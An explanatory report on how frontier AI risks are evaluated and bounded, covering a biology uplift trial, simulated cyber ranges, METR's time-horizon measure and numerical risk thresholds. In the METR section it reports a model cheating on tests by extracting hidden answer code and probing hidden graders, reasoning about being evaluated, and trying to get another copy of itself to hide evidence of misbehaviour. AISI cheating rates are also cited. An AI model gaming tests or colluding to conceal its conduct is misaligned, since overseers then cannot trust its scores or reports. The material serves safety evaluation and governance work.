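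Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but they had to work out without scientific instructions how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

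The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, made no difference, or multiplied it by about two and a half. The result counts against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for these people using these models.

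Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

Some other results favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses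 more of the data, but it cannot replace the main result because they chose the model after the trial and it concerns single tasks.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Part of the problem may have been how participants used the models, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trained biologist might have spotted the wrong answers and asked better questions.

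The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would have made success harder. But later models are more capable and people are getting better at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result also does not show whether developers were right to add safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, because an upper limit of 2.62 does not rule out substantial help to novices.

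### A simulated attack on a company

Hacking is easier to test because the model can do the whole job on computers. Many evaluations are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level exercises. A year earlier, no model had completed any at that level. But each exercise covers only a few skills, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

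AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses the data and groups the steps into nine milestones. It reports a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A tool condenses the model's earlier work so that the model can keep going.

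Only some models have completed all 32 steps:

| Model | AISI's report | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

The earlier GPT-5.5 figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Partial progress also varied. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first Mythos version completed 22.

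Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap as large as three successes against six would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence that the newer version is better comes partly from a second range, Cooling Tower, which it solved in three of ten attempts and the earlier version never solved. Scores on The Last Ones were still rising when the models reached their limit of 100 million tokens.

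The range was also an easy target because it had no defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker to find (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The US firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The model had to take control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that they completed. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra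 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The result is striking but has limits. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to notice the attack and respond. AISI had turned off some of Windows' defences because they did not work well in the simulation, and disabled the models' own safeguards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

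Irregular, an outside evaluator, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not break into any that were fully hardened. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network lacked some defences. The ambiguity matters because OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, refers to attacks on "hardened" targets.

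### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model many software tasks, records how long skilled people take to complete each one, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

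In a simplified version of the curve, the chance of success at a task is

p = 1 / (1 + t / h)

where t is the time that a person needs and h is the time horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in the test take people 16 hours. If a model solves 80% of them, its horizon works out at 64 hours. If it solves 90%, the answer is 144 hours. One more success in ten long tasks would more than double the result, because the point where the curve reaches 50% lies well beyond any task that the model attempted.

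METR (2026) ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the model's cheating made it worse. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its interim submissions to uncover details of the hidden tests that would score its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

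METR's standard method is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR left out the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

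None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. But finding a hidden flaw in a test system is itself a skill relevant to hacking risk, and the standard score leaves it out.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but the main independent measurement provided little support for it.

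### What a model tends to do

Cheating depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, so measuring it requires a different kind of test. Testers put a model in a situation where it could misbehave, without asking it to, and count how often it does. AISI did this with five models in hacking exercises, as The Decoder reported in July. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models did not clearly cheat more. AISI thinks training methods strongly influence the rate, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

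These rates are lower bounds, because AISI used an AI model to look for cheating and it may have missed some. Asking the models did not help much, since they described their actions as wrong in fewer than half the cases. The rates also depend on the situation. METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in hacking exercises may be a poor guide to the same model's behavior in an accounting department.

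Testing can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every thousand runs, a tester who makes 475 runs has a 62% chance of never seeing it. If a company then runs the model a million times a day, it would happen about a thousand times every day.

### Monitoring after release

After release, developers can examine how people use a model, and users, victims and security researchers can report problems. This lets developers learn about actual misuse, ban accounts and repair safeguards. Anthropic based its account of the 2025 espionage campaign on how its own models were used. Monitoring can also start before release, when only the company's staff use a model. METR credits OpenAI's internal monitoring with revealing several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

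Monitoring is incomplete. A developer may see someone ask for computer code but not see what that person does with it. Incident reports are often voluntary. Monitoring stops working once a developer publishes the model's weights.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra in cyberattacks during 2027. Developers may therefore have less than a year to learn from monitoring a dangerous ability in closed models before it appears in open models, which they cannot monitor.

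### The evaluation gap

Researchers use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model does in tests and what happens in real use. Tests can overstate or understate a model's effect. In the biology trial, novices got less help from AI than written tests would have suggested. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. In hacking tests, low token budgets made models look weaker than they were.

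Part of the gap comes from tests that are too easy. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer show which is better or the limits of their ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, even on the small budget, and Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra included two groups of tasks with an average success rate of 100%. METR's measure was already imprecise before GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes a METR employee calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

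Harder tests take time to build, partly because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow hacking tasks, including only a few of the longest.

A test can also be difficult without resembling real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are so unlike real work that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI could replace skilled workers. A computer scores the answers, the model does not have to deal with anyone else, and its mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that METR based its estimates of how long the tasks take humans on a small and biased sample of its peers. METR had itself acknowledged most of the differences from real work. Witkin is right that a time horizon is a poor predictor of how AI will affect office jobs. But the results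 are more useful for risk management, because breaking into a computer, like METR's tasks, has a clear measure of success.

METR's later results support part of his criticism. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where they had to use judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

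Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as METR saw when GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in. This is a greater problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model only has to follow the rules during the test to pass a behaviour test, but has to hide something it can do to fail an ability test on purpose.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably have noticed something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A weakness of this argument is that good behaviour would then count against a model as much as bad behaviour does. METR responds that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

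Even without deception, passing a test does not show that a dangerous ability is absent. A model that could complete an attack in a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Results can also go out of date very quickly, and a score of zero does not show how close the next model is to succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved it in every completed run.

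### Ways to narrow the gap

Developers can leave a safety margin by acting before a test shows that a model is dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it took precautions while testing continued. By September, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra as a model with that level of ability. A margin makes sense when tests are likely to understate ability, but it means developers will sometimes restrict harmless models. Tests cannot determine how large the margin should be, which depends on how bad the harm could be.

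Testers can also test more often. AISI's figure for Mythos on The Last Ones doubled between two versions with the same name, so a single test before launch is not enough. A new tool, a better scaffold or a larger budget can justify another test even when the model has not changed.

Better measures would help with saturation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model faster, and the results for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, this measure shows partial progress and has no obvious ceiling. However, METR considers its estimate of the human costs very uncertain.

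Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims, and they have less reason than the developer to want a low score. How much they can find out depends on their access, which developers have mostly granted voluntarily. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions that relied on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

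METR got much deeper access to Anthropic later in 2026, when it spent 11 weeks examining the company's use of AI in its own research. It could include models that the company had never released, which tests of public products would have missed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat such self-reports as a measure of progress.

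Even when outside evaluators have enough access to be thorough, readers may be unable to check their conclusions. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for that figure from the public report. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that the cuts included most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account could help competitors, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement.

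Field evidence avoids some of the artificiality of tests. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He bases this partly on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, which no simulation can supply. AISI also plans to track how well AI-assisted searches find weaknesses in real systems. This kind of evidence accumulates quickly in cybersecurity because attacks are common and most are survivable. With biological weapons, waiting for field evidence would mean waiting for an attack. The best substitute is probably to repeat trials like that of Hong and colleagues with newer models, more participants and better training in using the models.

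## How much risk is acceptable, and how limits are set

A risk tolerance is a level of risk that a developer, or a whole industry, must not exceed. Ideally it states how severe a harm is and the highest probability allowed for it over a set period, such as a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that costs more than $500 million. A promise to avoid "unacceptable risk" is not enough, because nobody can check whether a company has kept it.

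The best-known limit is the one in the airliner example, which the US Federal Aviation Administration set at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Manufacturers cannot relax it to meet a deadline. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to cover a billion hours. But a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year, with a failure rate exactly at the limit, would still have a catastrophic failure about every 20 years on average.

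Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Risks between these two limits are a matter of judgement.

The effect of a risk limit depends on what it applies to as well as on the number chosen. Aviation's limit applies to each hour of flight, so the expected number of accidents grows as people fly more. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance for AI as the total risk that society is willing to accept. A limit for each company does not by itself limit that total, which grows with the number of companies. If five companies each allowed themselves a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9% a year.

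For harms that are hard to express in money or deaths, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a scenario in words and attaching a probability to it. Their example is a yearly chance of no more than 10% that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only an illustration and would be very lax by aviation's standards, but it is specific enough for outsiders to dispute.

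### Fault trees and event trees

To check whether a technology's risk is within a limit, analysts need to estimate the probability of the harm. The worst harms are rare or have never happened, so analysts usually cannot do this by counting past cases. They use fault trees and event trees, as in the airliner example, to break the harm into smaller events whose probabilities they can estimate separately.

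Suppose a fault tree starts with criminals getting into a company's network. They could trick an employee with a fake email or exploit a flaw in the company's software. Either is enough, so the analyst joins the two causes with an "or". If the email works with a probability of 0.5 and the flaw with a probability of 0.2, and the two are independent, the criminals get in with a probability of

0.5 + 0.2 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

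The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both methods work. When an event needs all of its causes, the analyst joins them with an "and" and multiplies their probabilities.

An event tree shows what may happen after the criminals get in. They may or may not gain control of the important systems, and if they do, the company may or may not notice in time. Each possibility adds a branch. The analyst finds the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the branches that lead to it.

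A risk model can give a distorted result if it combines causes in the wrong way. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that someone making a biological weapon could obtain the pathogen by several routes. A model that included only one route would make an attack look less likely than it is.

Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, AI could increase the risk most at the steps where attackers usually fail. If attackers already succeed at planning half of the time, perfect advice on planning can at most double the overall probability of an attack. If they succeed at another step only once in a hundred attempts, help with that step could increase that probability up to a hundredfold. This is why it matters so much whether AI can help novices with the physical work of making a biological weapon or only with the knowledge.

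### From a tolerance to measurable thresholds

A developer cannot directly measure the yearly risk of a $500 million cyberattack, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into thresholds for two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, indicates how high the risk is. A key control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block, indicates how well the safeguards work. They connect the two with a rule that if a model reaches a certain score, its safeguards must reach a certain level.

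In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must secure the model against theft to a particular level. This keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and its model's ability can work out how good the safeguards must be. If the safeguards are as good as anyone can make them, the tolerance determines how capable the model may be. A developer that has already chosen its model and safeguards has also chosen a level of risk, even if it hasn't calculated that level.

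Campos and colleagues think few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers will often have to limit what their models can do. They say a developer that cannot reach the required level of safeguards must pause development. They also describe risk tolerance as a budget. A company that wants its model to be good at programming might allow more of the total risk to come from cyberattacks, which leaves less for other kinds of risk.

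Key risk indicators can come from outside developments as well as from tests of a model. For example, a rise in the criminal use of AI, or a new tool that makes existing models more effective, can show that the risk has changed.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The risk tolerance is a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that costs more than $500 million. To cause that much damage, an attacker has to complete four steps. A capable model with no safeguards attracts more attackers and helps them with the first three steps, but it does not affect the last, which depends mainly on how much the victim has to lose.

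| | Without AI | With an unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 30 |
| Get into the network | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Take control of important systems | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Avoid detection for long enough | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cause more than $500 million in damage | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | about 0.1% | about 3.5% |

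The chance that one attempt succeeds, p, is the product of the four steps. With n attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the unguarded model, this is 1 − (1 − 0.0012)^30, or about 3.5%, which is well over the limit.

Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that deny the model's help in a share b of the attempts. The blocked attackers carry on without the model, so their chance of success falls to 0.0001 but not to zero. The average chance of success is then

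(1 − b) × 0.0012 + b × 0.0001

To keep the yearly risk at 1% with 30 attempts, this average must be at most about 0.000335, so the safeguards must block about 79% of attempts. (If blocked attackers gave up instead, 72% would be enough.) If experts judged that a model gives this much help once it scores 60% on some hacking test, the threshold would be 60% for the key risk indicator and 79% for the key control indicator.

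If the best available safeguards blocked only half of the attempts, the yearly risk would be about 1.9%. The developer would then have to accept a risk nearly twice the original tolerance, or release a model that gave attackers less than half the chance of success.

The answer depends heavily on the last step, which is also the hardest to estimate because attacks on this scale are rare. The next table changes only that step, in both columns of the example.

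| Chance that an attack costs more than $500 million | Yearly risk with an unguarded model | Share of attempts that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1.8% | about 48% |
| 0.02 | about 3.5% | about 79% |
| 0.04 | about 7% | about 94% |

Doubling the last step from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the required share from 79% to 94%, so only 6% of attempts may get the model's help, down from 21%. Above about 0.067, even perfect safeguards would not be enough, because 30 attackers without AI help would already exceed the limit. The conclusion that the unguarded model exceeds the limit is much more reliable than the 79% figure, because it holds in every row.

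The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. But one flaw in widely used software could let many attackers succeed in the same year, which would make several huge attacks in one year more likely than the formula implies.

Each number must be the chance of passing that step after passing all the earlier ones, whether or not the steps are independent. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who pass each of two steps 90% of the time, and the other half are novices who pass each step 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of passing each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. The true chance of passing both is 41%, because most attackers who reach the second step are experts.

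The 79% also refers to whole attempts, not single requests. If a filter has an independent 79% chance of blocking each request, an attacker who tries five wordings will get at least one through 69% of the time. A developer that measured only single requests could think it had met the threshold when it was far short of it.

### Capability thresholds

In practice, companies mostly set limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe these capability thresholds as a substitute for measuring risk itself. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording that three companies use, which in simpler terms is as follows:

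| Company and threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws, without people doing the work |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
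| Google DeepMind (cyber) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (chemical and biological) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (chemical and biological) | Significantly help attackers such as expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

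OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. A hospital can conclude from this that the model is capable of very serious attacks, but not how probable an attack is, because that also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how many people want to attack hospitals.

A practical advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model's abilities before release without having to predict how many criminals will use it or how much money their victims will lose. But the wording of these thresholds is often open to interpretation. In April 2026 Anthropic said that even CB-1 was too vague for it to be confident whether a model had crossed it. It also acknowledged that many models already gave the "significant help" described in CB-2, if the words were taken literally. Anthropic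 judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2, because a literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. This judgement may be sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold that the company does not take literally.

The thresholds also differ between companies. OpenAI's are based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's are based on how much harm the model would add, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Anthropic had postponed setting a cyber threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped the cyber category from its policy.

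The difference had an effect in April 2026, when OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, added safeguards, limited some access to trusted users and published its test results. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy had no cyber threshold that would trigger them.

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard under which a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete the whole attack on The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens. Both models would have crossed this threshold. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so the rule changes nothing. The test could also miss a capable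 model, since ten failures in a row do not prove that a model lacks the ability.

Limits on computing power are another option. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that both the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order used them to pick out models for closer attention. Such limits are easy to apply because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use. But computing power is an even less direct measure of risk than ability, since two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

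OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to setting a real risk tolerance. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also allows for safety margins, like the precautions the company took with Astra in August 2026.

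OpenAI's framework sets no maximum probability of harm. The company uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable" level, which it does not quantify. If OpenAI estimated a 2% yearly chance of an incident that killed more than 50 people, an outsider could not tell from the framework whether the company would have to stop.

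### Marginal risk

Some companies also consider a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers choose different baselines, including what people can do without AI. For its High threshold on biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The most contentious baseline is what rivals already offer.

There is a good argument for comparing a model's risks with those of its rivals. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding a new one prevents little harm, and could increase it if customers stay with a rival whose safeguards are weaker.

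The total risk can keep rising if every company makes this comparison, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose, in another invented example, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.1%, and companies take turns releasing models that each add 0.2 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after five releases the total is 1.1%, which is over a 1% limit.

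A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, avoids this problem because the standard of comparison does not move. A limit on total risk also avoids it. But once existing models have reached that limit, the next company has to hold back a model that adds almost no risk while its rivals keep selling theirs, and it will understandably object.

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that apply to every company, partly because if one company uses a weaker threshold, the others come under pressure to follow. The companies recognise the problem. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection.

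### Attempts to estimate the risk

Since 2025, several teams have tried to replace invented numbers with real estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an early attempt to have experts estimate risk from AI test scores. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also uses structured expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

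Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed the idea into a full method. Analysts choose a set of scenarios, break each one into quantities and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how those quantities would change if AI models could solve harder test problems. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer calculates the risk many times, using random values from the ranges, to show how uncertain the final result is.

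*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how much damage a success causes, then multiplied the four to get the expected damage per year. The figures for a world without AI came from sources such as police reports and security companies, and a specialist reviewed each model.

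The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, and nine accepted. The scenario required each expert to estimate ten numbers at each of five levels of AI ability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

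The other eight scenarios would have taken far more of the experts' time, so the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. For the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the AI's.

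In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell, partly because the AI making the estimates predicted that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the fall may also come partly from the method, because that AI gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if AI has no effect on the attackers.

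A cybersecurity expert checked all the AI's estimates for implausible values. This could catch gross errors, but it could not show that the estimates were right, because no data directly link test scores to real losses. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They assumed that attackers could get past every safeguard and did not model how defenders would respond.

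The results are also hard to compare with a tolerance for catastrophes. Murray and colleagues estimated the average damage per year, but an average of $5 million could mean many small thefts or a 1% chance of losing $500 million. Only the large loss would count against the tolerance in the worked example. The researchers acknowledge that extreme losses need separate modelling, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

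Anterola and colleagues came closer to working out how effective safeguards need to be. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion). On their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, access restrictions and other safeguards would have to reduce it to about 1.5% of that $67.9 billion.

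The $1 billion figure comes from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law refers to a single incident and the estimate is a total for the year. About 73% of the extra damage comes from common crimes such as email fraud, where AI may also help defenders. Even if better defences cancelled out all of that damage, more than $18 billion would remain.

These figures are uncertain because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves. They had no measurements of how much harm different kinds of access would prevent, and they adjusted the damage from each type of crime so that the total came to $500 billion. They are confident only that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion. This conclusion depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers, but it has a large margin for error and holds even if cybercrime costs just $100 billion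 a year.

For biological weapons, they decided there was too little evidence to give a number. Existing tests mostly measure what a model knows, and there are no agreed tests of AI's effect on some of the later and most dangerous steps. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a model that breaks the existing trend in AI progress, because the harm could happen in too many ways.

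### Are the numbers just guesses?

An obvious objection to numerical risk limits is that the numbers are guesses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions or involve great uncertainty. For the most extreme risks, expert opinion is too divided for a developer to work out from it how strong its safeguards should be. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

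AI models' answers vary less, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so this agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right.

A number can also make a guess look more scientific than it is. In the worked example, a company that wanted to release its model could choose 0.01 for the last step instead of 0.04. Its safeguards would then have to block only 48% of attempts rather than 94%, and few readers would notice that this assumption was the reason.

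A company accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about a company that says the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. The company will use some risk tolerance in the meantime, so it could state it. In the worked example, a company whose safeguards block half of all attempts accepts a yearly risk of about 1.9%. The risk is the same if the company never calculates it, but then nobody outside the company can object to it.

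This is a strong argument for disclosure, though it does not make the estimates more accurate. A company could reasonably answer that it does not know whether the risk is 0.2% or 20%, but it could then publish that range. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), as discussed by Murray and colleagues, use broad bands of probability instead of exact figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be numerical even when the uncertainty is large, so that people can tell when they are getting close to them. It recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as new evidence arrives.

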